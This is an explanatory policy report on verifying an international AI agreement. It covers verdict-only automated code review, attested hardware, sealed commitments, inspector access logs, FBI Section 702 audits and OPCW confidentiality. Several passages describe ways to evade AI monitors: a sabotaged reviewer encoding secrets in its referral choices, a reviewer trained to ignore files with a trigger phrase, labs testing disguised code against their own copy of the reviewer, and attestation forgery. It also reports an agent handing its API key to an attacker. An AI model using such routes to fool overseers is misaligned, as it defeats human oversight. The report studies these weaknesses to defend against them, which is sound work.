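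Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and people can easily copy a small model onto a home computer. Scher therefore thinks this kind of monitoring could give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant groups of chips. Agent logs could replace most screen capture at a declared laboratory, but neither logs nor screen capture would reveal an agent working on hardware that inspectors had never found.

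## Automated review that reports only findings

People could not read everything a laboratory's researchers and AI agents write, so software would have to read most of it first. Developers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to find bugs and security holes in new code. Scher suggests adapting some of these tools to look for restricted research and report only what is relevant to compliance.

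### How one code change becomes a verdict

The review would have four steps.

1. **Agree.** The host state and the verification authority choose the program, its questions and every answer it may give.
2. **Read.** The program runs on a computer at the laboratory.
3. **Report.** It sends out one of the agreed answers and nothing else.
4. **Escalate.** If the answer is a referral, a person reads that item in a reading room.

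In this invented example, an engineer changes 42 lines of training code so that a model trains on the hardest data last. The program reads the change, the surrounding files, the log of the job that ran them and the project's declaration. It also has a list of training methods that predate the agreement, including older secrets that the laboratory added in encrypted form. It then works through three questions.

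| Question | How the program answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change affect how a model learns? | Reads the code | Yes |
| Is the method on the list? | Compares the code with each entry | No |
| Does it save more computation than the agreement allows? | Trains a small model both ways and compares the cost | Yes |

These answers stay in the building, and the authority receives one of four verdicts: "clear", "refer", "not enough information" or "unreadable file". A verdict carries two bits of information, while the 42 lines contain 13,440 bits, at 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character. A free-text finding would reveal more than a verdict. Scher's sample finding, "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research", takes up 688 bits.

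The number of bits an automated review reports doesn't measure the harm of disclosing them. If inspectors could ask whether a laboratory trains on the hardest data last, a one-bit "yes" would reveal a trade secret. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The questions should therefore be general, fixed in advance and the same for every laboratory.

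Messages are harder to review than code because their meaning depends on what the sender and recipient already know. In the engineer's message about dialysis, data ordering and the navy, the program could send inspectors only the sentence about data ordering. But it might miss the same information in a reply such as "your trick worked". The General Data Protection Regulation also treats automated reading as processing of personal data, so a program that searched everyone's messages would still intrude on people nobody suspects. Continuous review should cover code and agent logs, and the program should read messages only when inspectors could have justified requesting them.

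### Anthropic's trial with outside researchers

The nearest real trial of this kind of review used chatbot conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that it had let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study how people use its Claude models without the teams reading any conversations. Each team wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a software tool, grouped similar answers, and the teams received a description of each group and its size.

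The software discarded any group with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked every remaining description. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

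Anthropic's contracts with the teams let it review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to withhold information that would help people break its usage rules, and to check accuracy. It removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study and gave its reasons. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading answers. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

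The main weakness of this arrangement for an inspection is that Anthropic controlled the evidence. It ran the software, drew the samples, excluded business customers and had the final say on what to share. The Imperial researchers tested whether an outsider could identify users from the results, but not whether Anthropic had put the agreed questions to an honestly drawn sample, which an inspector would most need to know.

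The trial also showed that the wording of a question can easily distort the answers. Anthropic warned the teams that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one, and that its descriptions tend to overstate harm. Nobody could read the conversations to correct such errors. The teams had practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's own traffic. An authority that tested its questions on public code could likewise find that some fail inside a laboratory.

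Reporting only on groups is also a poor way to find a violation, because one restricted experiment among thousands of lawful ones would fall below the minimum group size. Differential privacy, a stronger guarantee, would make this worse because it limits how far any one record can affect the result. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* criticises Clio's protections as hard to formalise and audit, and offers differential privacy instead. Google is a competitor of Anthropic, which developed Clio.

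In its strictest form, differential privacy means that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so if a system raised false alarms in 1 per cent of lawful months, it could catch a single violating record at most about 2.7 per cent of the time. Differential privacy therefore suits publishing statistics about inspections, but not finding a single experiment that broke the rules.

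### Hardware that shows which program ran

Another part of Google's design is more useful to inspectors because it limits what the company running the software can do. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes an AI model that answers questions inside a trusted execution environment. This environment is a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory and keeps out the computer's other software, including the operating system.

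The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. The inspector sends it a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it together with that number, using a secret key from the manufacturer:

attestation = Sign(secret key; fingerprint of program, random number)

The inspector verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and checks that the fingerprint matches that of the agreed program. The random number prevents the laboratory from reusing an old attestation. These checks do not show that the program received every record or that its answer was right.

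*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a trusted intermediary between parties who will not show one another their data. In one example, which resembles a treaty inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and can output only "YES" or "NO".

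Their scheme requires a model that is competent enough for the job and keeps nothing between tasks, and data that can move only along agreed routes. In January 2025 they considered these conditions only partly achievable. For example, the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee that nothing stayed in memory, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on.

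Duddu and He (2026) describe what they call the first working version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a single H100. Fingerprinting each model took about a minute and was done once, after which attestation added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time. A second model, from a different company, checked each answer for leaks in about nine seconds. Purely cryptographic methods can avoid trusting the chip, but one that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word.

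Without protection, hostile questions made Duddu and He's models reveal sensitive details in 49 to 100 per cent of answers. Extra training and the second model cut this to 4 per cent or less. They call their leakage figures a lower bound, because the software that marked sensitive details could have missed some. It looked for items such as names and places, and an unpublished training method would be harder to recognise. A program limited to four verdicts avoids most of this problem because it cannot write sentences.

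Physical attacks, which Duddu and He exclude from their scope, raise the larger doubt. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read a server's memory traffic and extract Intel attestation keys. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a laboratory hosting the review would have. With a stolen key, the laboratory could forge a statement that the agreed program had run.

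States would also have to trust the manufacturer, which is awkward for China if the chips come from Intel or Nvidia. According to Baker and colleagues, checking whether a finished chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem. They suggest building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. A locked room at the laboratory, with seals and cameras from both sides, would serve the same purpose for automated review.

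### Sealing records before anyone asks for them

Secure hardware cannot prevent a laboratory from rewriting its records before the program reads them, but the authority would be able to detect the change if the laboratory had already sent it fingerprints of the original records. Cryptographers call such a fingerprint a commitment because the laboratory can reveal the record later but cannot substitute another.

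Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The North Korean government could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks, then reveal one site at a time. The United States would have a complete declaration but couldn't use it as a list of targets.

The method arranges the fingerprints in a tree. If a laboratory ran 4,000 computing jobs in a month, software would fingerprint each job's record, then fingerprint those fingerprints in pairs, repeating until a single 32-byte fingerprint remained. The authority would store only that one. To open one job later, the laboratory would reveal that job's record and the 12 other fingerprints (384 bytes in total) needed to recompute the stored one, while the other 3,999 records stayed sealed.

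The laboratory needs to mix a secret random number into each record before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a rival could guess a short secret, such as "hardest data last", fingerprint the guess, and check whether the two fingerprints match. Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from an outside party, which proves that the laboratory made the commitment after receiving that number.

The North Korean scheme divides the country into 151,200 grid points, and North Korea commits to an entry for every point, even when nothing is there. If the United States suspected a particular place, North Korea could open that entry and show whether it had declared a site there, without revealing any other entries. A laboratory could likewise commit to an entry for each hour of chip time. If a power meter showed that a rack was busy at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, inspectors could ask the laboratory to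 open the entry for that rack and hour, and an entry marked "idle" would contradict the meter.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

Between 1996 and 2002, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem: how to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Their answer was an information barrier, in which a detector measures the radiation, a computer compares the measurements with agreed thresholds, and inspectors see only a red or green light. The project ended without any inspections.

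The host must be confident that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be confident that the host has not rigged the green light. Britain and Norway began a project in 2007 that tried to satisfy both by designing a device together. Another safeguard is to build several identical devices and let inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Inspectors at AI laboratories could do the same with the review computers.

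In 2014 Glaser, with Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed a test that never records the secret. Inspectors compare a warhead with a known genuine one by firing neutrons through both. Suppose 300 neutrons pass through one part of a genuine warhead and 700 through another. The host secretly preloads the detectors behind those parts with counts of 700 and 300, so a genuine warhead brings both to 1,000, apart from random variation. The inspectors choose which preloaded set goes with which warhead, so the host cannot prepare a special set for a fake. If the warheads match, the inspectors see a flat reading that reveals nothing about the design.

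This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a mathematical version in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* for tracking warheads throughout their lives. A laboratory could use a mathematical version to prove that the jobs in its sealed log add up to fewer than 10^24 operations. It is much harder to prove that none of the jobs used a new method, because nobody has defined "new" in a way that can be calculated exactly.

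| Method | What it can prove | What both sides must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Which program ran | The manufacturer and the machine's physical security | On sale, but open to attack by whoever holds the machine |
| AI model in secure hardware | That the agreed model gave the verdict | The hardware and the model's judgement | Research prototype |
| Sealed commitments | That a record has not changed | That the record was true at the start | Ready to use |
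| Information barriers | That a measurement passes a threshold | The measuring device | Prototypes for warheads |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That an exact statement about sealed records is true | The sealed records | Usable for simple sums, too slow for AI review |

Companies already use attested hardware with customers who broadly trust them. Google's Private AI Compute, for instance, uses it to run AI models on users' data. An agreement between rival states could start with commitments and a jointly guarded review computer, while people continued to check a share of the results.

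### Missing records and false ones

*VET Your Agent* (2025) considers how to check an AI agent that runs on someone else's computer. It assumes that the owner may swap the model, alter the input, suppress results or show only the favourable ones. A laboratory under inspection could try all of these. Attestation would expose a swapped model, provided the key was safe. If every sealed record had to produce a verdict, suppressed results would be easy to notice, because inspectors would expect 4,000 verdicts from 4,000 records.

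False input is the hardest form of cheating to detect. A laboratory could seal harmless code and run something else, so inspectors would need to compare the sealed logs with power meter readings and rerun some of the jobs.

### A reviewer that fails to notice

An AI reviewer can also miss a problem that is in plain view. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested this with six sets of records about changes to computer networks. The researchers made four altered versions of each, with defects such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw data. Two AI models assessed every set three times and accepted all 24 altered versions, while a simple rule-based program rejected them all.

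That comparison favours the simple program, since the researchers wrote its rules for those four defects. Both AI models also came from OpenAI, and one was a "mini" version. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on two similar reviewers. If each missed 10 per cent of violations independently, both would miss only 1 per cent, but if they always missed the same ones, the second would add nothing. A better pair would be an AI model and a rule-based program, or models from different developers.

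Shumailov and colleagues found a similar weakness. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. It more often wrote a correct program to do the checking. Current models are much stronger, but having the model write a program to do the checking would still help inspectors, because both sides can read and test an ordinary program before using it.

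If both sides can inspect the reviewer, a laboratory with its own copy could also disguise restricted code and test it privately until it passed. To make this harder, the authority could approve several reviewers and choose among them at random after the laboratory has sealed its code, so that the laboratory would have to fool all of them to be sure of passing.

Planted test cases can measure how often the reviewer fails. The authority would send encrypted examples of restricted code directly into the secure hardware, mixed with the laboratory's real changes. If the reviewer caught all 60 examples planted, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 5 per cent of violations like them. The authority would need to replace the examples regularly, because a violator would try to invent something unlike them. It should also include harmless examples, to detect a reviewer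 that refers everything.

### Secrets hidden in the verdicts

The host's main fear is that the program has been built to spy. A sabotaged program could encode a secret in its choice of which changes to refer. The instruction "show the model the hardest data last", for example, has 36 characters, or 288 bits. There are about 2^319 ways to pick 40 changes out of 4,000, so referring just 1 per cent of a month's changes would be enough to transmit it.

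The authority could close most of this channel by accepting less detailed reports. Readers from countries without a leading laboratory would examine each referral on site. The authority would learn only how many remained unresolved, and it would receive that number at a fixed hour each month so that the timing could not carry a message. A number from 0 to 40 carries at most 5.4 bits of information.

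Joint builds make sabotage harder because each side reads the program's source code, compiles it on its own machines and checks that the result has the same fingerprint as the other side's. In slides on Google's system, Tandon (2026) presents open code, repeatable builds and secure hardware as the way to prove which program handles private data.

The same check is weaker for an AI model, because nobody can read billions of parameters as they would read code. Matching fingerprints show that both sides have the same model, but someone may have trained it to ignore any file containing a secret phrase. Each side could therefore supply its own reviewer, and an alarm from either would trigger a referral. A sabotaged reviewer could not then hide a violation from the other, but it could still send a message through false referrals, so every verdict should pass through a short counting program that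 both sides can read in full.

### Checking a verdict and appealing against it

A verdict reported without evidence gives a laboratory no grounds to dispute it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that keeps the evidence for each decision, including the checks it ran and the points it could not settle. The researchers tried it on 445 records of AI agents doing computer tasks, and it judged them more accurately than the best simpler AI reviewer they tested. In one case, the official test had passed software that broke a stated requirement, and the program kept an example of the failure that anyone could rerun.

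A treaty reviewer could keep the same kind of file, but it would contain the laboratory's methods, so it should stay encrypted there. Only the readers handling a referral or an appeal should open it.

The laboratory and the researcher concerned should both be able to appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. In the worked example, the engineer might show that the reference list omitted a 2023 paper describing the same data ordering. The readers would compare the paper with the 42 lines, clear the change and correct the list. Since violations are rare and most referrals would be false alarms, no laboratory or researcher should be penalized solely because of the program's finding.

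The authority also needs a way to challenge "clear" verdicts, or it might not notice that the automated reviewer was missing violations. Each month the readers could open a small random sample of cleared changes, chosen after the laboratory had sealed its records. Because this would show the readers some lawful code, the agreement should cap the sample and let the laboratory ask for different readers when a passage contains an algorithmic secret.

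## Auditing the inspectors and remedying breaches

Automated review would reduce what inspectors read, but they would still open some code, messages and employment records. Limits on what they may open offer little protection unless someone can detect when an inspector breaks them. Auditors would rely mainly on the access log, the tamper-evident record of inspectors' searches.

### What goes in the log

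This invented entry comes from the case of the 12 unexplained jobs, where inspectors searched two weeks of project messages.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Inspector 14, using her own login | Whether door records put her in the room |
| When | 3 March, 10:42 to 10:55 | Whether her authority to search was still valid |
| Item or search | "Data ordering", in nine people's messages; 40 results, 12 opened | Whether she kept to the approved people and dates |
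| Treaty question | Annex A, question 3, with a sentence of explanation | Whether the search could help to answer it |
| Approval | Outside reviewer's decision no. 27 | Whether it came before the search |
| Taken away | 60 words of notes, no copies | Whether the notes match |

Before any results appear, the reading-room computer should write the entry automatically, and the inspector should type only the explanation. Each inspector needs a separate login.

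The agreement also has to define what counts as a search. Suppose an inspector properly opens a list of 600 messages, then filters it to show only one engineer's. She now has a file on one person, so the filter should count as a second search that needs its own reason. Any question she asks an AI model about the files should also count as a separate search and need its own reason.

### Making later changes visible

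To make the log tamper-evident, the computer calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it, a method called hash-chaining:

Fₙ = H(Fₙ₋₁, Eₙ)

Here Eₙ is the nth entry, Fₙ is its fingerprint, and H is the function that produces fingerprints. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. With a starting fingerprint of zero, entries of 12, 45 and 30 give fingerprints of 12, 29 and 33. If someone later changes the second entry to 46, the fingerprints become 12, 30 and 40. Anyone who wrote down the final 33 can see that an earlier entry has changed.

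Many other sets of entries would also end in 33, so the toy version is easy to cheat. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two logs that produce the same value.

Chaining does not prevent tampering if one party holds the only copy, because that party can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The authority might want to hide an improper search, and the host might want to invent one. The computer should therefore send the encrypted entries and the latest fingerprint to the authority, the host and a neutral auditor every night. No one could then change an old entry without being detected unless all three cooperated, and if one party accidentally deleted its copy, two would remain.

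The chain shows that nobody has altered the entries, but not that they are complete. If the computer failed to record a search, the chain would still be intact. To look for gaps, the auditor could run 20 test searches a month at unannounced times and check that all 20 appear in the log.

### When the host may read it

The host has the strongest motive to check the log, but reading it during an inquiry would reveal whom inspectors suspect. Drafters can deal with this conflict in three main ways.

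| Arrangement | What the host learns during the inquiry | When someone could stop an abuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Nothing | After the finding | A stolen secret may have been in use for months |
| Sealed entries | How many searches inspectors made, and when | Once someone opens the entries | Nobody is reading them |
| Neutral reader | Nothing, if the reader is discreet | The same day | Another person could leak or misjudge |

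Combining these options works better than using any one alone. The host receives sealed entries every night, so the authority cannot edit the log before releasing it. A neutral reader sees the entries as inspectors make them and can stop a search that goes too far. The host gets the key to the entries after the finding, or after six months if the inquiry is still open, unless a judge agrees to a longer delay. Without that deadline, the authority could hide its searches by never finishing an inquiry.

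The number of log entries can reveal information even when the entries are sealed. If 40 arrive on the day inspectors ask about the hardware team, the host can guess what they were looking for. The computer could prevent this by sending the same number every night, say 200, with blank entries making up the difference. Both sides must also have examined the computer, since a host that records the inspector's keystrokes can see what the inspector typed without reading the log.

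The released version should leave out anything that identifies an informant. It should also replace employees' names with code numbers, because a manager might punish people for attracting the inspectors' attention. The authority could tell those employees separately that it had searched their messages.

### How much a random audit finds

Suppose inspectors make 5,000 searches in a year and 100 of them (2 per cent) are improper. An auditor who checks 150 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one improper search (1 − 0.98^150). That chance is much lower if fewer searches are improper.

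| Improper searches among 5,000 | Chance that a random 150 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

If only one of the 5,000 searches were improper, the auditor would have to check 4,750 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of picking it. This assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search. If there were several improper searches and half of them looked proper on paper, a sample with a 95 per cent chance of including at least one would have about a 78 per cent chance of including one the auditor could recognise.

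Auditors can do better by checking the most dangerous searches first. If 200 of the 5,000 logged searches involved private messages or algorithmic secrets, the auditor could read all 200 and a random 150 of the rest. At 10 minutes per search, that would take about 58 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole log.

Random audits should therefore deter habitual misuse, such as looking up colleagues out of curiosity or reusing one vague reason for every search, but they are unlikely to deter a spy who needs only one search. They also miss an inspector who opens a file for a legitimate reason and remembers what it says, and any spying done outside the logged system, such as with the hidden antennas that American operatives reportedly used in Iraq.

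### FBI searches under Section 702

The best-measured precedent is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those targets, and staff at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the messages for those Americans by name.

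The FBI's search rules resemble a purpose limit. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains that each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will, and avoid retrieving more than necessary.

For years, the FBI did not make its staff write down why they were searching surveillance data for information about an American, although the CIA and the National Security Agency did. In 2018 the court that supervises the surveillance programme ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution. The FBI added written justifications in 2019, but let staff choose a reason from a drop-down menu. It set up an audit office in 2020.

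These first reforms did not fix the problem. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, violations peaked between late 2020 and early 2021, and the Justice Department judged more than 278,000 searches improper. The inspector general lists searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The FBI tightened its search rules from 2021. Staff had to explain each search for an American in their own words before seeing the results, and lawyers had to approve batches of 100 or more searches. The system also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, a setting that had led some staff to search that data without knowing it. A 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days.

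After these changes, the FBI's own auditors found that 96 per cent of searches followed the rules, up 14 points, HSToday reported in 2023. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department put compliance at 98.6 per cent for searches about Americans in the year after the 2024 law. The FBI recorded 5,518 such searches in 2024, which at that rate implies roughly 80 improper ones a year.

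The fall from 278,000 to about 80 overstates what the audits achieved. The two figures cover different kinds of search. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans also fell, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Several officials told the inspector general they worried that staff were avoiding searches they ought to run. Inspectors who fear punishment for honest mistakes could likewise miss a violation.

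The count of about 80 is also incomplete, because a filtering tool let FBI staff narrow results to one American's messages without the approval, justification and records that the law required. Just Security argues that the true number of searches, and therefore the compliance rate, is unknown for 2024 and 2025.

In March 2026 the supervising court objected to the filters, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The court's opinion was still secret in late October, so the details come from press reports. Eight days after the ruling, the government published *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that put compliance at 98.9 per cent. It did not mention the ruling, according to Wired.

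The useful evidence for an AI agreement is about how to design controls on searches. Having staff pick a reason for a search from a menu did little, while written explanations, prior approval and safer default settings came before a large improvement. The FBI introduced several of these at about the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Auditing every recorded search is feasible at this scale, since both the Justice Department and the FBI's audit office reviewed all the recorded searches for Americans, but neither could audit searches that the system hadn't recorded.

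The programme's legal basis lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's yearly approval expires, as KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says that approval expires on 17 March 2027. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill.

### How the OPCW protects what its inspectors learn

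An access log records what an inspector reads, but the authority must also protect the information that inspectors bring back to its headquarters. The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants, has a policy that sorts confidential information into three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do (OPCW, 2019).

| OPCW level | Harm from disclosure | OPCW examples | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
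| Restricted | Some | Routine letters, general reports on results | Number of visits to each laboratory |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished production methods | Findings, job logs without names |
| Highly protected | Serious | Process diagrams, customer lists, samples | Algorithmic secrets, staff messages |

The state that supplies information chooses its confidentiality level. That protects the host but could slow an inspection if the host marked everything "highly protected". An earlier version of the policy, OPCW (2006), says that a state may not use confidentiality to hide a violation.

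Under the need-to-know rule, staff may read only the confidential information their post requires, even if their clearance covers more. Each job description lists that information. The organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see information about that state's sites. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, according to OPCW (2015).

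Inspectors can often leave the most sensitive material at the plant and consult it only during the visit, as inspectors at AI laboratories would with view-only access.

If information may have leaked, the OPCW's director-general investigates, and states must help as far as they can. A separate Confidentiality Commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. OPCW members appointed 20 people to it in 1997, according to the organisation's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). An AI authority would need a similar body, because its own director could hardly judge a complaint that the authority had leaked a state's secrets.

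The OPCW's best-known leaks came from inside the organisation in 2019 and concerned its inquiry into a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. An internal engineering assessment that cast doubt on the official account appeared online that May, and WikiLeaks published more internal documents later in the year.

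The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an investigation. In February 2020 he announced its finding that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality obligations. He said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their supporters said the OPCW had suppressed the inspectors' evidence. The documents stayed online, and the OPCW could not dismiss the two men because they had already left.

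Secrecy agreements did not prevent these leaks, which grew out of a dispute over whether the report was honest. An AI authority could let dissenting inspectors attach a sealed objection to any finding and require reviewers from outside the inspection team to read it and reply. Inspectors might still leak, but they could no longer claim that they had no other way to be heard.

### Inspectors as targets

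Outsiders will also try to steal what inspectors hold. The evaluator METR already faces this problem. It sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only one project team may see. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those working on its evaluation can see the model's outputs.

METR's rules also cover less obvious leaks. Staff must keep secrets out of calendar titles, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. They should not confirm that METR has no access to a model, because someone could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

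METR (2026) reports that attackers still got close twice in 2026. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An app on the server, built with AI-written code, had a flaw that turned off its login check. An attacker got in and asked an agent for its key to public AI models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credit. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work also involves heavy use and frequent error messages.

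In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, a bug in a public website made some unpublished test data accessible. The data was in a database that METR had meant only for material about non-sensitive models, but some sensitive output had ended up there by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug.

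METR says it found no sign that attackers had exploited the bug or reached sensitive information in either incident. That is mostly METR's own account, although a security consultant checked its findings on the first incident. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added alerts for unusual spending.

A verification authority would be a more attractive target, since it might hold findings and work histories from every major laboratory, and its attackers would include intelligence agencies. METR's misfiled data also shows that labels alone are not enough. The safest arrangement is to leave code, messages and sealed exhibits at the laboratory, so that a thief who broke into the authority's headquarters could take only findings and encrypted logs.

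### Punishing an inspector

The quickest sanction is to suspend an inspector's access. The FBI immediately suspends access for anyone involved in an improper Section 702 search, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers*. In an AI inspection, a laboratory that was violating the agreement could abuse the same rule by accusing every inspector who came close to finding the violation. The authority should therefore be able to send a replacement within a day, and the laboratory's deadlines should keep running in the meantime.

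Dismissal suits serious or repeated breaches, but the sanction should depend on intent. Since 2023, FBI staff who repeatedly make improper searches through negligence have faced escalating consequences, while reckless or deliberate cases go to the bureau's internal investigators. Dismissed inspectors still remember what they learned, and resentment may give them a reason to sell it.

Criminal prosecution is a stronger threat, but someone would first have to waive the inspector's immunity. The OPCW's director-general can waive it after a serious breach. At an AI authority, an independent panel should make that decision, because a director might protect a friend or give in to a powerful government.

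The agreement also has to specify which country prosecutes leaks. The host has a motive to punish an inspector who found a violation, and the inspector's home state may have received the secret. The panel could limit any waiver of immunity to a specified charge in a country that neither gained nor lost from the leak. That country would need a law making the disclosure a crime wherever it happened.

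None of these measures would punish a government that recruited an inspector. The agreement could bar that state's nationals from sensitive inspections for a fixed period and make the state pay for the damage. But since the United States and China could each veto a penalty in the draft agreement's Executive Council, a penalty against either would have to follow automatically from the panel's decision. Even then, nobody could easily force either country to pay.

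### Who pays for a leaked secret

Once a rival has learned a laboratory's training method, the disclosure can't be undone, even if the laboratory recovers the stolen drive. The method also legally stops being a trade secret once it is widely known. A court could order the rival not to use it, but the order would be hard to enforce in another country. Compensation is therefore the main remedy for the company, though it does little for a state whose adversary now has the method.

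Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. A 1998 US law fills part of that gap by letting companies sue the US government over leaks by international inspectors, but a laboratory elsewhere would depend on its own country's law. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. If the agreement benefits every party, it is hard to justify leaving one laboratory to bear the losses from a leak.

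A compensation fund financed by the parties would be fairer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors visit 20 laboratories a year, that each inspection adds a 2 per cent chance of a leak, and that the fund pays up to $200 million per leak. The expected cost is at most $80 million a year. If leaks are independent, a $400 million reserve, refilled every year, would fall short about once in 140 years. The cap would still leave some laboratories undercompensated, since rivals in the earlier invented example saved as much as $1.35 billion from one leaked method.

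The laboratory would still have to show that the secret came from an inspector. The access log would help by showing who had opened the file. A rival that claimed to have found the method independently could open its sealed records from before the inspection. If they already contained the method, the inspectors were not the source. Even if they did not, the rival might have found it later without help.

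If it remains unclear whether an inspector was responsible for a leak, the fund could pay in proportion to the probability that one was. A laboratory that lost $100 million, with a 40 per cent chance that an inspector was responsible, would receive $40 million. This would sometimes compensate companies that had lost nothing to inspectors, but it would avoid deciding every disputed case entirely in favour of one side. To discourage inflated claims, each laboratory could declare the value of its main secrets to the neutral auditor before the inspection and pay a small premium on the total. It could then claim no more than it had declared.
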